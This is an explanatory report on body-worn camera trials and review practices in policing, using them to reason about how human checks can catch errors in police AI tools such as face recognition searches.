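# What police oversight technology trials suggest about human control of AI in law enforcement

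## How cameras and human checks are meant to control police conduct

A body camera is a small video and audio recorder worn on a police officer's uniform. Forces in Britain and Australia began trying them in the 2000s. American forces adopted them quickly in the 2010s, after police killings of Black Americans set off national protests. *Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 60% of local US police departments had fully deployed them by 2016. Supporters expected the recordings to restrain officers and to give investigators better evidence than two conflicting accounts.

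Police forces now also use artificial intelligence, for instance to search stored photographs for a face, and the usual safeguard against errors is to have a person check the output. Cameras and human checks both rely on somebody to look, notice what is wrong and do something about it.

### What the camera saves and who can see it

New York City has the largest body camera programme in the United States, with cameras on more than 29,500 officers, and the NYPD's *Body Worn Cameras* (2026) describes how they work. A camera on standby films continuously but keeps only the last 60 seconds. Officers activate the camera, switching it from standby to recording, by pressing a button. An automatic signal can also activate it, which in New York comes from an officer's Taser. The camera then saves the preceding 60 seconds as silent video and records picture and sound until the officer presses the button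 again. Officers can stop a recording but cannot pause or mute it.

The buffer saves some of the footage that a late activation would miss, but without sound, and only if the officer had the camera switched on. Chicago's buffer lasts 120 seconds and is also silent. The Chicago Police Department's order *Body Worn Cameras* (2026) requires officers to record nearly all law enforcement activity and specifies when recording should begin. On a traffic stop, it should begin when the officer turns on the emergency lights. In most cases, a person still has to press the button to start recording.

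At the end of the shift, the officer puts the camera in a dock, which uploads the recordings to cloud storage. New York keeps homicide videos indefinitely, arrest videos for five years and the rest for 39 months, and the officer who made the recording picks the category. Chicago requires recordings to be kept for only 90 days, or at least two years if someone flags them. Staff flag encounters that ended in a detention, supervisors flag uses of force, and internal affairs flags anything tied to a complaint. If a rude or unlawful encounter involved neither detention nor force, the recording may be deleted before a citizen complains four months later.

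Access to footage is mostly limited to the police. In New York, the only outsider with direct access to the storage system is the court monitor in *Floyd v. City of New York*, the stop-and-frisk litigation. A court monitor is an outside expert appointed by a judge to check whether a police force obeys the court's orders. The city's Civilian Complaint Review Board investigates misconduct but gets its video from the police department, sometimes with parts removed. In Chicago, investigators from the civilian accountability office can view footage directly in the system, as far as their clearance allows.

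An officer who has seen the video can fit their story to it, so some forces limit when officers can watch their own footage. Chicago lets officers watch it before writing up an ordinary incident, but not after a shooting, a death or a serious injury, or when they must answer a complaint. Techdirt's *Body Cam Report Shows Fewer Agencies Are Allowing Cops To View Footage* (2023) quotes a review of 127 policies by the Police Executive Research Forum, a US policing organisation. The share of agencies that let officers view video of a critical incident before giving a statement had fallen to 56%, from 92% in a 2019 federal review.

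### Why filming might change behaviour

Researchers have mostly relied on two explanations of how cameras might change police conduct. The first is self-awareness. People who know they are being watched compare their behaviour with the rules and behave more acceptably. The second is deterrence, in which the camera makes officers think they are more likely to be caught and punished for misconduct. Researchers have used both explanations from the start. *The Effect of Body Worn Cameras on Police Use of Force* (2015), a report on an early randomised trial in Rialto, California, set out to test how knowing they are observed affects people's compliance, and used deterrence theory to frame the question.

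Self-awareness requires only that an officer remember the camera, whereas deterrence also requires the officer to believe that somebody will watch the recording and act on it. That belief could fade in a force where nobody ever does. The two explanations are hard to separate in practice, and the Rialto researchers did not really try. In a later paper that Lum and colleagues quote, they attributed the effect of self-awareness to "the perceived certainty of punishment".

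The camera also records the citizen, who may calm down after noticing it. This makes any result harder to interpret, because officers use less force on people who resist less. Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016) likewise acknowledged in *Contagious Accountability* that a fall in complaints might come from officers following procedure, suspects behaving better, or both.

There is some reason to doubt the part of the theory about citizens. Lum and colleagues cite three studies in which most citizens could not remember whether the officer had worn a camera. *Body-worn cameras to prevent workplace aggression among ticket inspectors* (Friis, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that most passengers in its pilot on Danish public transport did not notice the camera. Making cameras more conspicuous may not help. Police1, a trade news site, reports that an experiment with bright "VIDEO & AUDIO"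 stickers in Miami Beach undercut the idea that more visible cameras further reduce force.

Cameras could also backfire. One hypothesis is that a filmed officer becomes so self-conscious that he loses control of the encounter and gets assaulted. Friis and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely observed encounters with a camera present, so they have largely inferred all of these mechanisms from total counts of use-of-force incidents, complaints and assaults.

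### The oversight chain

Deterrence depends on consequences, and a recording leads to one only if several other things happen first. The steps between misconduct and a consequence form an oversight chain, which can be written as a product of probabilities:

P(consequence given misconduct) = P(recorded) × P(kept and accessible) × P(viewed) × P(judged a breach) × P(acted on)

Each term is the probability that a step succeeds, given that the earlier steps did. P(viewed), for example, is the chance that a reviewer watches a recording of misconduct, given that the recording exists and the reviewer can open it. The formula covers only consequences based on the camera's recording, not those based on other evidence, such as a bystander's phone video.

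In a hypothetical police force, officers record 80% of misconduct, and 90% of those recordings stay accessible. Supervisors watch 5% of the accessible recordings, recognise a breach in half of those they watch, and act on half of the breaches they recognise. They therefore act on 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.009 of all misconduct, or about 1 case in 110, although perhaps only the viewing rate looks scandalous on its own.

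| Step | Invented value | Chance of a consequence if the value rises by 0.1 | Chance if the step never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.8 | 1 in 99 | 1 in 89 |
| Kept and accessible | 0.9 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Viewed | 0.05 | 1 in 37 | 1 in 6 |
| Judged a breach | 0.5 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 56 |
| Acted on | 0.5 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 56 |

Because the terms multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the result. But only a low term has room to double, and adding ten percentage points raises the result far more at the weakest step, which in this example is viewing. Perfect activation would barely raise the total, whereas watching all the footage would multiply it by twenty. Automated footage review targets this step with software that transcribes or analyses recordings and flags what officers do. The gain assumes that the later steps work as well as before, but a supervisor with twenty times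 as many cases may judge each one more hastily.

Real forces will have different weak points. In Philadelphia, the Citizens Police Oversight Commission (2026) found that officers in the 22nd District recorded 28% of the incidents that required it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports 62% and 73% for two other districts. Replacing 0.8 with 0.28 in the invented chain lowers the result to roughly 1 in 320. Even 28% may be too high for incidents involving misconduct, since the audit counted all incidents that required recording, and an officer about to break the rules has more reason than most to leave the camera off.

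When officers don't record an incident, it is also harder to review later. Newsday reports that officers in Suffolk County, New York, failed to activate cameras in 83 incidents that the county's Human Rights Commission reviewed over a year. When internal affairs cited missing video or audio as grounds for calling a complaint unsubstantiated, the commission could not agree.

The chance that someone watches a recording also varies with the kind of misconduct. In Chicago, a lieutenant or more senior officer must watch the video whenever an officer's use of force requires a formal report, and supervisors must watch it when they investigate a complaint. The lieutenant in charge of each district watch also reviews one randomly selected recording per tour of duty. If supervisors follow these rules, someone will almost certainly watch footage of reported force, but whether anyone sees an illegal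 search that draws no complaint depends largely on the random selection. New York's sergeants review a sample of footage every month, and court-ordered audits have since measured how well those reviews work.

### The matching chain for an AI error

Human oversight of AI is an arrangement in which people can notice an AI system's errors and correct or stop them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that it has to be deliberate, with named people who have the training and the time, and that the test of it is whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. The chain is shorter than the one for cameras:

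P(error stopped) = P(shown to a person) × P(examined) × P(recognised as wrong) × P(stopped in time)

Suppose a face recognition search returns a candidate list, a ranked set of possible matches, with the wrong man at the top. The system has to show the list to an officer, who has to study the faces properly, see that the top one is not the man in the picture, and make that clear to colleagues before they make an arrest. Gaube and colleagues arrive at similar requirements from research on perception and control. The right information has to be available, and the person has to detect it, interpret it correctly, be able to intervene, and have a feasible way to do so.

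A camera can improve police conduct more than the actual risk of punishment would suggest, because an officer who overestimates that risk may behave well anyway. Human checks have no similar effect on a face recognition program. It returns just as many wrong matches whether or not a detective might look closely, so any error the detective misses goes through.

A police force can add human review at different points. In the strictest arrangement, an officer approves each AI output before anyone acts on it. This ensures that a person sees every output, but examining each one becomes much harder as the volume grows. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating.

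The alternative is to let the system run while someone watches and steps in when something looks wrong. That saves labour, but it depends on the watcher staying alert or on an alarm going off. People can also control the technology through policies on which system the force buys, what officers may use it for, what score counts as a match, and when to switch it off. Such policies can reduce errors across thousands of searches, but they won't catch a mistaken match in a particular search. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of performance over time, and compliance oversight, and argue that effective oversight often needs all three.

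### What the person doing the checking needs

This literature now uses the conditions for effective oversight from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which both Gaube and colleagues and Faas and colleagues credit. On this account, oversight is effective if and only if the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and intentions that fit the role.

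Causal power means being able to make a real difference. Sterz and colleagues rule out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or actions that the workplace ignores by default. A detective whose doubts about a match go into a file that nobody opens has a pseudo-option. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. Self-control means being able to decide on an action and carry it through, which exhaustion or a very dull job can prevent. Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk.

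Sterz and colleagues base the four conditions on philosophical argument rather than experiment. People need roughly power, knowledge and self-control before anyone can hold them morally responsible for an outcome, so Sterz and colleagues sum up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Words like "sufficient" and "fitting" leave open how much of each condition is enough. Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness by noting that contexts differ, which is reasonable, but it would make a police force's claim to meet all four conditions hard to dispute. *Don't blame me* (2026) offers some related evidence from an experiment with a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. This finding concerns how responsible people feel, not how many errors they catch.

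The practical warnings in Sterz and colleagues' paper apply closely to police work. They describe a role conflict when the person who uses a system also has to guard against its errors. A detective who needs a suspect and must also check the system's match is in that position. They also discuss automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which grows when the machine is usually right. Accountability measures can also backfire, because people who have to file a report whenever they overrule the system may stop overruling it.

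All four conditions apply outside AI too. A sergeant reviewing body camera footage needs the authority to start discipline, a usable recording, time to concentrate, and a willingness to find fault with officers he works with every day.

This overlap makes body cameras worth studying for what they suggest about human control of police AI. Lum and colleagues found 30 studies up to September 2019 that compared officers with and without cameras. But camera trials observe the officer, whereas with an AI system the officer or supervisor usually has to do the observing. Whether officers use less force on film is therefore weak evidence about whether a detective will spot a wrong match. How police review footage is better evidence, because with both cameras and AI the police organisation decides who does the reviewing, how much time they get, and what happens to a colleague when they find a problem.

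## Randomised trials of body cameras

Police forces that buy cameras usually also write new rules and retrain officers, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the cameras from the effects of the other changes. In a randomised trial, cameras are assigned at random, so researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the cameras. Some trials randomise officers, who then wear a camera throughout the trial or not at all. Others randomise shifts, so the same officer may wear a camera on one shift and not the next. Either design can understate a real effect, and much of the argument about these trials is over how much they understated it.

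### Rialto and Washington

According to Lum and colleagues, the first randomised trial of body cameras was probably the one completed in Rialto, California, in 2012. Over 12 months, officers worked 988 shifts, each randomly assigned to be with or without cameras. Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland (2014) found in *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force* that officers were roughly twice as likely to use force on shifts without cameras. Complaints from the public fell from 0.7 per 1,000 contacts before the trial to 0.07 during it.

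The 90% fall in complaints compares two periods, so the randomisation does not support it. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime programmes, the difference in complaints between shifts with and without cameras was not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could easily have produced it. The result on force does compare those shifts, but it is weaker than its fame suggests. *Monitoring Technology* (Barbosa, Fetzer and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a later Brazilian trial, describes it as barely significant at the 10% level, which means that if cameras had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least that large in nearly one trial out of ten. The Rialto researchers also published a corrected results table in 2019, which they said left their findings unchanged.

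The trial in Washington, DC, was much larger and randomly assigned cameras by officer instead of by shift. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) followed 2,224 officers and found very small, statistically insignificant effects on force and complaints. Policing activity and court outcomes also barely changed. The researchers had registered their analysis plan in advance, so they could not choose a favourable outcome afterwards. They concluded that people should expect less from cameras, at least in places like Washington.

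### Results in other cities

Later trials did not settle the disagreement. The table gives several results as CrimeSolutions summarises them.

| Place | Use of force | Complaints | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Fell | Fell | Complaints also fell against officers without cameras in the same districts |
| Birmingham, England | Fell | – | Fewer injured citizens, no significant change in injured officers |
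| New York | No significant change in arrests with force | Fell | More stop reports, but stops less likely to be lawful |
| Milwaukee | No significant change | No significant change | Fewer stops of individuals, more foot patrols |
| Australia | Rated as a negative effect | Rated as a negative effect | More field interviews, no fall in assaults on officers |

Better record-keeping may partly explain why stops recorded by New York officers with cameras looked less lawful on average. Those officers filed more stop reports. If they would otherwise have left their most doubtful stops unreported, including those stops would lower the average even if nobody's conduct had got worse.

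The Las Vegas trial had a more encouraging result, at least for use of force. Its researchers, Braga, Coldren and colleagues, found a significant fall, which Barbosa and colleagues describe as smaller than the one in Brazil. But the trial randomised only officers who volunteered for a camera, so it gives a fair comparison between volunteers without showing how reluctant officers, presumably the ones police chiefs worry about most, would respond.

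Some trials were too small to detect much. In Spokane, Washington, 82 patrol officers got cameras in May 2015 and another 67 got them six months later. White, Gaub and Todak (2017), in *Exploring the Potential for Body-Worn Cameras to Reduce Violence in Police–Citizen Encounters*, report about one use of force per 1,000 calls, so there were few incidents to compare. They put the trial's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect, at 28% for force and 7% for complaints. Complaints against the first group dropped from nine to two when the cameras arrived, then rose to seven over the following six months. White and colleagues write that the department's leaders were pleased with the early falls and unconcerned about statistical significance.

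A large trial in Rocinha, a favela in Rio de Janeiro, covered 857 officers and 52,000 shifts between December 2015 and November 2016, according to Scientia's *Police Body Worn Cameras in Rio's Favelas*. Officers were supposed to film every interaction with civilians but produced very little footage, and Barbosa and colleagues report that the trial found no effect on use of force.

### When officers choose what to record

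Low activation became the leading explanation for disappointing results after ten trials, all of which randomised shifts. *Wearing Body Cameras Increases Assaults Against Officers* (2016) combines their results, which cover 2.2 million officer-hours in police areas with just over two million residents. On average, cameras changed the rate of force by 0.021 standard deviations, a negligible amount. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.089 to 0.130, so cameras may have slightly reduced or slightly increased force.

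Assaults on officers, however, rose by 0.176 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.061 to 0.290. The effect is small by the usual conventions, but the interval excludes zero. Cameras may provoke some people or make officers hesitate. Officers with video evidence may also be more willing to report a shove they would otherwise have ignored. The smaller Spokane trial found no link between cameras and officer injuries, which are harder to leave out of the records, but it had only 15% statistical power for that outcome.

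Several of the same researchers then regrouped the ten trials by how closely officers had followed the recording rules. According to figures given by White and colleagues, force fell by 37% when officers switched on the camera at the start of an encounter and told the citizen about it, but rose by 71% when they did not follow the rules. This would explain an average effect of zero. It is also psychologically plausible, since an officer who decides when to film has less reason to fear the camera.

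The trials randomised which shifts had cameras, but not which officers followed the rules. Forces where officers reliably activate their cameras probably differ in other ways, such as stricter sergeants or better training, and those differences could change how cameras work there. Violent encounters could also cause poor compliance. If a fight starts as an officer steps out of the car, the officer has no time to activate the camera or announce it. Ten trials are also few to divide into groups, because one unusual force can swing a group's result. In the Rialto paper, Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland had themselves warned that trials are hard to interpret when the people delivering the treatment can decide whether to deliver it.

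The results of a trial in Phoenix do not fit the theory well. Researchers asked 144 randomly chosen officers to wear a camera, and only 47 agreed. The department later required 35 randomly selected officers to wear one, and the study ran for 18 months. Huff, Katz and Hedberg (2020), in *A randomized controlled trial of the impact of body-worn camera activation*, found that assigning officers a camera made no difference to arrests or complaints. Incidents in which officers activated their cameras were less likely to lead to a complaint, but more likely to end in an arrest or the use of force.

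Simply comparing recorded and unrecorded incidents would not show the effect of recording, because officers film some kinds of incident far more than others. In an earlier, non-randomised pilot in Phoenix, officers activated cameras in 39% of incidents involving violent offences and 6.5% of traffic offences, according to CrimeSolutions. Huff and colleagues tried to address this problem with an instrumental variable. The method measures how camera assignment changed outcomes and attributes that change to the extra recording that assignment caused. This assumes that a camera has no effect while it is off. If officers behave differently merely because they are wearing a camera, the method wrongly attributes that change to activation.

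Officers' discretion probably changes the effects of body cameras, but the trials' results differ on the direction of that change. A cleaner test would give every officer a camera and randomly assign which cameras switch on automatically.

### Why complaints fell in both groups

In seven trials with 1,847 officers and 4,264 shifts, Ariel and colleagues found that complaints fell by 93% from before the trials to during them, and by about as much on shifts without cameras as on shifts with them. The difference between the two kinds of shift was 0.053 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.163 to 0.269.

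Their explanation is "contagious accountability", in which officers who learn to behave well on camera carry the habit into their other shifts and spread it through the force. If so, the control shifts had received much of the treatment too. Such exposure of the comparison group to the measure being tested is called contamination, and it shrinks the measured effect.

A trial in which both groups improve equally gives no evidence that the treatment caused the improvement. If complaints fall equally on shifts with and without cameras, only a before-and-after comparison remains, and other changes in those forces could have caused the fall. A chief who agrees to a camera trial may also be tightening supervision. Forces may sign up after an unusually bad year, in which case complaints would probably have fallen anyway.

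Spokane shows how large such a swing can be. Between May and October 2013, the officers who later joined the trial received 59 complaints. In the next six months they received 16, a fall of 73%, before the city had started even its small camera pilot. If the cameras had been introduced that November, they would have appeared to cause the fall.

People may also complain less because they know the police have video, even if officers treat them no differently. If people could not tell which officers were filming, this would lower complaints in both groups. In Spokane, where officers did not have to announce the camera, White and colleagues found that only 28.5% of 249 people with recorded encounters knew about the recording.

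In Rialto, complaints fell on all shifts, but force remained about twice as common on shifts without cameras. This is a more specific problem for the contagion theory, because if the same officers were carrying their filmed habits into unfilmed shifts, rates of force should have converged as well. Defenders of the theory could fairly reply that complaints had become too rare for any difference between shifts to show, but then the data cannot establish contagion either.

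The best evidence for contagion comes from Boston, because that trial included districts without any cameras. CrimeSolutions reports that complaints against officers without cameras who worked alongside camera-wearing colleagues fell relative to complaints in those districts. General trends would have affected both groups, so some good behaviour, or at least some reluctance to complain, seems to spread. But it is unknown how much of the 93% fall this explains.

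### How contamination shrinks an effect

Contamination can also happen without any change of habit, because officers work together. When an officer without a camera shares a car with a partner who has one, the partner's camera films them both.

Suppose that a group of officers would use force 100 times without cameras, and that cameras truly halve this to 50. If 60% of the control officers' incidents are also filmed, they will use force 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70 times. The trial compares 50 with 70, or 0.5/0.7, and shows a fall of only 29%. In general, if r is the true ratio of filmed to unfilmed force and c is the contaminated share of control incidents, then

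measured ratio = r / (1 − c(1 − r))

With the same true effect, the measured fall in force would be 41% at 30% contamination and 9% at 90% contamination. If cameras really cut force by 20%, the measured fall at 60% contamination would be 9%, which many trials could not distinguish from zero.

Under the formula, if cameras have no effect, r is 1 and the measured ratio is 1 whatever the value of c. Contamination of this sort cannot turn a fall into a rise, so it does not explain the extra force in Phoenix or the extra assaults in the ten trials. It could have hidden a benefit in Washington or Milwaukee, but a large benefit would disappear completely only if nearly all the control officers' incidents were filmed.

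How often partners' cameras filmed control officers is mostly unknown. If half of all officers wear cameras and work in random pairs, a partner will film half of a control officer's incidents, and three quarters of all dispatches will have at least one camera. Barbosa and colleagues reviewed 12 studies that compared officers with and without cameras. They could establish whether officers worked in groups for only six of the studies, and in four of those six, officers did.

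### Santa Catarina

The Brazilian trial was designed to address this problem. It ran for 14 weeks from September 2018 in five precincts of Santa Catarina, with the state's military police, who handle ordinary patrols and emergency calls despite their name. 150 officers were randomly assigned cameras and 295 were not. On two randomly chosen days each week, nobody starting a shift got a camera, and the armoury staff who handed them out were told which days only the evening before.

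The researchers then compared dispatches instead of officers. They counted a dispatch as treated if at least one attending officer had been assigned a camera, whether or not anyone switched it on. They had given cameras to only a third of officers because they estimated from a simulation that this would put a camera at about half of all dispatches. On ordinary days, 7,803 dispatches were treated and 5,461 were not. Dispatch operators did not know which crews had cameras, so they could not steer those crews to easier calls, and the researchers found no sign that officers with cameras avoided rough areas or started fewer encounters themselves.

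Officers reported using force in 0.69% of dispatches without a camera and 0.26% of those with one, a fall of 61.2%. Barbosa and colleagues give the same 61.2% figure in their earlier drafts and in the version published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in September 2025. A combined index of force, handcuffing or arrests, and charges such as resisting the police fell by 47%. Most of that fall came from force. Handcuffing or arrests fell by 6% and the charges by 28%, but neither drop was statistically significant.

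This is the strongest result in favour of cameras from any of the trials, but it rests on few incidents. The control rate corresponds to about 38 dispatches with force, and the treated rate to about 20. The fall is very unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain. Judging by the standard error in the 2022 working paper, *De-escalation technology*, the data are compatible with anything from a 17% fall to the complete disappearance of force.

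The size of the reduction in force, 61%, is also odd. Officers recorded only 24% of the treated dispatches. The rules required recording only when officers met a citizen, and nearly half of control dispatches ended with no information about what had happened, so perhaps half of all dispatches called for a recording. Officers seem to have missed more than half of those. If cameras worked only while recording, and the recorded dispatches were typical, then preventing all force in them would have cut the total by only 24%. Either officers recorded mostly the encounters that were likely to turn violent, or a camera on standby restrains people too, or the true effect is smaller than 61%. A standby effect is quite plausible, since an officer cannot be sure that a partner will leave the camera off.

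The researchers noted differences by the rank of the officer wearing the camera. When a junior officer wore one, the crew recorded 25% of dispatches, and force fell significantly. When only more senior officers wore one, the crew recorded 18.9% of dispatches, and the fall in force was smaller and not significant. Junior officers may worry more about their careers, handle the technology better, or do more of the talking while their seniors supervise. A junior officer's camera also films the senior officer, reversing the usual direction of supervision.

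These ideas are interesting but rest on a weak comparison. Crews in which only senior officers wore cameras attended 1,186 dispatches, about 9% of the total, and Barbosa and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out equal effects. Their finding that cameras work mainly at calls the dispatcher had classed as low-risk is similarly weak. The estimated fall in force, in percentage points, was slightly larger at high-risk calls, though far less certain. However, the combined index fell almost five times as much, in absolute terms, in neighbourhoods where police had used more force before the trial, and this difference is statistically significant.

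Barbosa and colleagues argue that the gap between junior and senior officers suggests a change in police behaviour, since a camera looks the same to a citizen whatever the wearer's rank. The Miami Beach sticker experiment gives some independent reason to doubt that cameras work by calming citizens. Assaraf, Mouro and colleagues (2025) found in *Behind the yellow sticker* that, over six months, officers with stickers on their cameras used more force than officers without stickers, especially in encounters they had started.

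The days without cameras were meant to show whether good habits last. The researchers write that better paperwork continued on those days, but their claim that the effect on force disappeared is too strong. The working paper estimates that force fell by 0.20 percentage points on days without cameras, against 0.34 on ordinary days in the same analysis. The smaller figure is not significantly different from either zero or the larger figure, so officers may have gone straight back to their old ways or kept most of the improvement.

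Officers at treated dispatches reported domestic violence 69% more often, or about 150 extra cases. Cameras seem unlikely to have caused more domestic violence, so officers were probably writing up cases they would otherwise have let go. The main result, a fall in force, also relies on officers' own reports. Barbosa and colleagues reason that cameras make officers report more honestly, so the true fall may be even larger. This is convincing for recorded dispatches, but less so for the 76% that were not recorded, where an officer who kept the camera off might also have left the force out of the report.

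### The same data, analysed the old way

The researchers had found an effect where others had not, so they reanalysed their own trial using the cruder methods of earlier studies. When they compared officers with and without cameras, ignoring who had worked with whom, the estimated fall in the use of force shrank from 61.2% to 26.5%. When they compared ordinary days with camera-free days, it shrank to about 16% and was no longer significant. They also averaged each officer's record over the whole trial, much as the Washington researchers had done, and the effect was again smaller and not significant.

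Barbosa and colleagues conclude that the designs of earlier trials probably explain the mixed results. The measured effect did shrink, which supports them, but contamination does not easily explain by how much. By the formula above, a true fall of 61% would be measured as 26.5% only if about 77% of control officers' incidents were also filmed. With a third of officers wearing cameras and most crews working in pairs, the share should be nearer a third, and the measured fall should be around 51%. Bigger crews would raise the share, but probably not to 77%.

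The comparison of ordinary and camera-free days shows a similar discrepancy. Only 58% of dispatches on ordinary days had a camera, so a 61% reduction in force at those dispatches should have lowered force by about 35% overall, but the analysis found less than half that reduction. If some of the improved behaviour carried over to camera-free days, that would explain part of the gap.

The rest may be noise, or may come from differences in how the analyses weight incidents. All of these estimates have wide margins of error, and 26.5% is within the range compatible with the main result. Earlier trials could have missed a moderate effect, and the true effect in Santa Catarina may well be below 61%.

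The claims softened between versions. The 2022 working paper called earlier studies "plagued" by methodological issues and attributed the improvement in encounters entirely to low-risk calls. The January 2025 text, which is close to the published one, says that most earlier experiments were "potentially affected" by such issues and describes the comparison by risk as inconclusive. The researchers also had to drop part of their registered plan because the police data did not identify which officer used force and the complaint records were too poor to analyse.

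### What the trials counted, and who watched

Most of these trials counted uses of force rather than misconduct. The Rialto researchers treated all force as undesirable, whether or not it was justified. A fall in recorded force could therefore mean fewer beatings, or it could include cases where officers held back when they should have stepped in. Distinguishing between the two would require someone to examine the incidents one by one.

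Killings are too rare for trials of this size to show whether cameras reduce them. Barbosa and colleagues estimate that cameras in Santa Catarina returned $9.26 in benefits for every dollar spent, but about four fifths of the benefit comes from assuming that deaths would fall by the same 61% as use of force in general. Their data did not record whether anyone had died. The trials described here were also short, lasting between three and 18 months, and Spokane's early improvements disappeared within a year.

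The largest gap in these trials is that they randomised the camera, or the sticker on it, but not whether anybody watched the recordings. In Rialto, officers routinely viewed their own videos, so they may have improved by seeing themselves at work rather than through fear of punishment. According to CrimeSolutions, supervisors in Phoenix were supposed to inspect one randomly chosen video per officer each week. In Santa Catarina, the police reviewed videos and used them in assessments and training, but Barbosa and colleagues do not report how many. The researchers never had access to the recordings, so they could not check what the cameras had caught or whether supervisors had noticed it.

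A null result could therefore mean either that filming doesn't restrain officers or that officers in that city had correctly concluded that nobody would watch the footage. A trial could distinguish between these explanations by giving every officer a camera and randomly choosing whose recordings get reviewed. Researchers have since begun to do roughly this with automated footage review.

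## Pooled studies and comparisons between cities

Police use of force fell by more than half in the Santa Catarina trial and hardly changed in the Washington trial. A police chief in another city has no obvious reason to expect one result rather than the other. Pooling the studies gives an average that depends less on any single place. It also gives an estimate of how much results vary between places, which is probably more useful to the chief.

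### How pooling works

A meta-analysis converts the results of separate studies to a common scale and averages them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The main meta-analysis on body cameras is the one by Lum and colleagues for the Campbell Collaboration, an international network that publishes reviews of social research. Of the 30 studies they pooled, 20 were randomised trials. Where a study had data from before and after the cameras arrived, they calculated a ratio of ratios:

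relative rate = (camera group after ÷ camera group before) ÷ (comparison group after ÷ comparison group before)

If use-of-force incidents fall from 100 to 80 among officers with cameras, and from 100 to 90 among officers without them, the relative rate is 0.8 ÷ 0.9 = 0.89, a relative fall of 11%.

Lum and colleagues rejected the ten-trial study's use of standard deviations to report its results, because the size of an effect on that scale depends on the time unit used for counting. In a simulation, the same data gave an effect of −0.23 when counted by day and −1.45 when counted by month. The ten-trial study had claimed a significant rise in assaults on officers. When Lum and colleagues treated the ten trials as separate studies and used rates, the increase was 9.6%, with an interval from −14.2% to 39.9%. Five other studies averaged an increase of 34.2%, just short of statistical significance.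 Cameras may still lead to more assaults, but the ten trials that made this claim well known are no longer the best evidence for it.

Their model assumes that cameras have a different true effect in each place. It therefore produces two measures of uncertainty. The standard error, SE, describes how precisely the studies pin down the average. The other measure, written τ (tau), describes how widely the true effects are spread around that average. On a logarithmic scale, the two intervals are roughly:

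95% confidence interval = average ± 1.96 × SE

95% prediction interval = average ± 1.96 × √(SE² + τ²)

The confidence interval gives a range for the average effect across cities, while the prediction interval gives a range for the true effect in a new city. Adding studies shrinks the standard error of the average (SE), but the standard deviation of true effects across cities (τ) stays large if cities really do differ.

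### The pooled results

Lum and colleagues found that cameras reduced complaints by 16.6% on average, with a confidence interval from −30.0% to −0.7%. Use of force fell by 6.8% on average, but the interval ran from −19.5% to 7.9%, so the average effect could be zero or a small increase.

The prediction intervals are much wider. For force, τ is 0.303 and SE is about 0.075, so the interval runs from −49% to 72%. If the true effects follow a bell curve, cameras would increase force in about two out of five comparable places. For complaints, the interval runs from −46% to 28%, and they would increase in about one in five places. The spread for complaints is less certain because chance alone could explain the differences between those studies.

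*Body-Worn Cameras in Policing* (Williams, Weil and colleagues, 2021) added two newer studies to the same data. The first was the New York trial, which largely avoided contamination by assigning cameras to whole precincts. It covered 3,889 officers and found 21.1% fewer complaints, but even at that size, its estimate for force had an interval from −26% to 40%. The second was a 2020 draft by the economist Taeho Kim that compared departments that adopted cameras at different times. With both included, the average fall in force grew to 9.6% but remained statistically insignificant.

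*Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025), a broader review published by the American Institutes for Research, pooled 18 US studies of attempts to reduce police use of force. Ten of the studies were about cameras, and the others covered measures such as de-escalation training and federal oversight. The review's two averages are close to the earlier ones, but neither is statistically significant.

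| Source | Outcome | Average change | Confidence interval | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lum and colleagues | Force | −6.8% | −19.5% to 7.9% | −49% to 72% |
| Lum and colleagues | Complaints | −16.6% | −30.0% to −0.7% | −46% to 28% |
| Williams and colleagues | Force | −9.6% | −21.3% to 3.8% | – |
| Williams and colleagues | Complaints | −16.9% | −28.2% to −3.8% | – |
| Jefferys and colleagues | Force | −11% | −25% to 5% | −35% to 22% |
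| Jefferys and colleagues | Complaints | −18% | −39% to 12% | −43% to 22% |

The narrower prediction intervals in the 2025 review seem to leave out the variation between results from the same study, such as different measures of force. This variation was larger than the variation between studies, and including it would widen the range for force to roughly −56% to 80%.

The reviews share many trials, so these rows should not count as three independent confirmations. No newer pooled estimate seems to have replaced them. The College of Policing's updated evidence summary for forces in England and Wales, *Body-worn cameras* (2026), still relied on the Campbell review for police conduct. That review's search ended before the Santa Catarina results appeared.

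### Recording rules and volunteers

Lum and colleagues also looked at why results differed. Force fell by 15.8% in the 12 studies where officers had little or no choice about recording, and rose by 22.1% in the eight where they had wide discretion. Neither change is statistically significant, but the trend across levels of discretion is. The two studies with moderate discretion had the biggest fall, 59.2%, which doesn't fit the trend well.

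Officers' compliance with the rules made a clearer difference than the rules themselves. Use of force fell by 29.2% (interval −46.4% to −6.5%) in the five studies where officers mostly followed the trial's instructions, and rose by 20.1% in ten studies with poor compliance.

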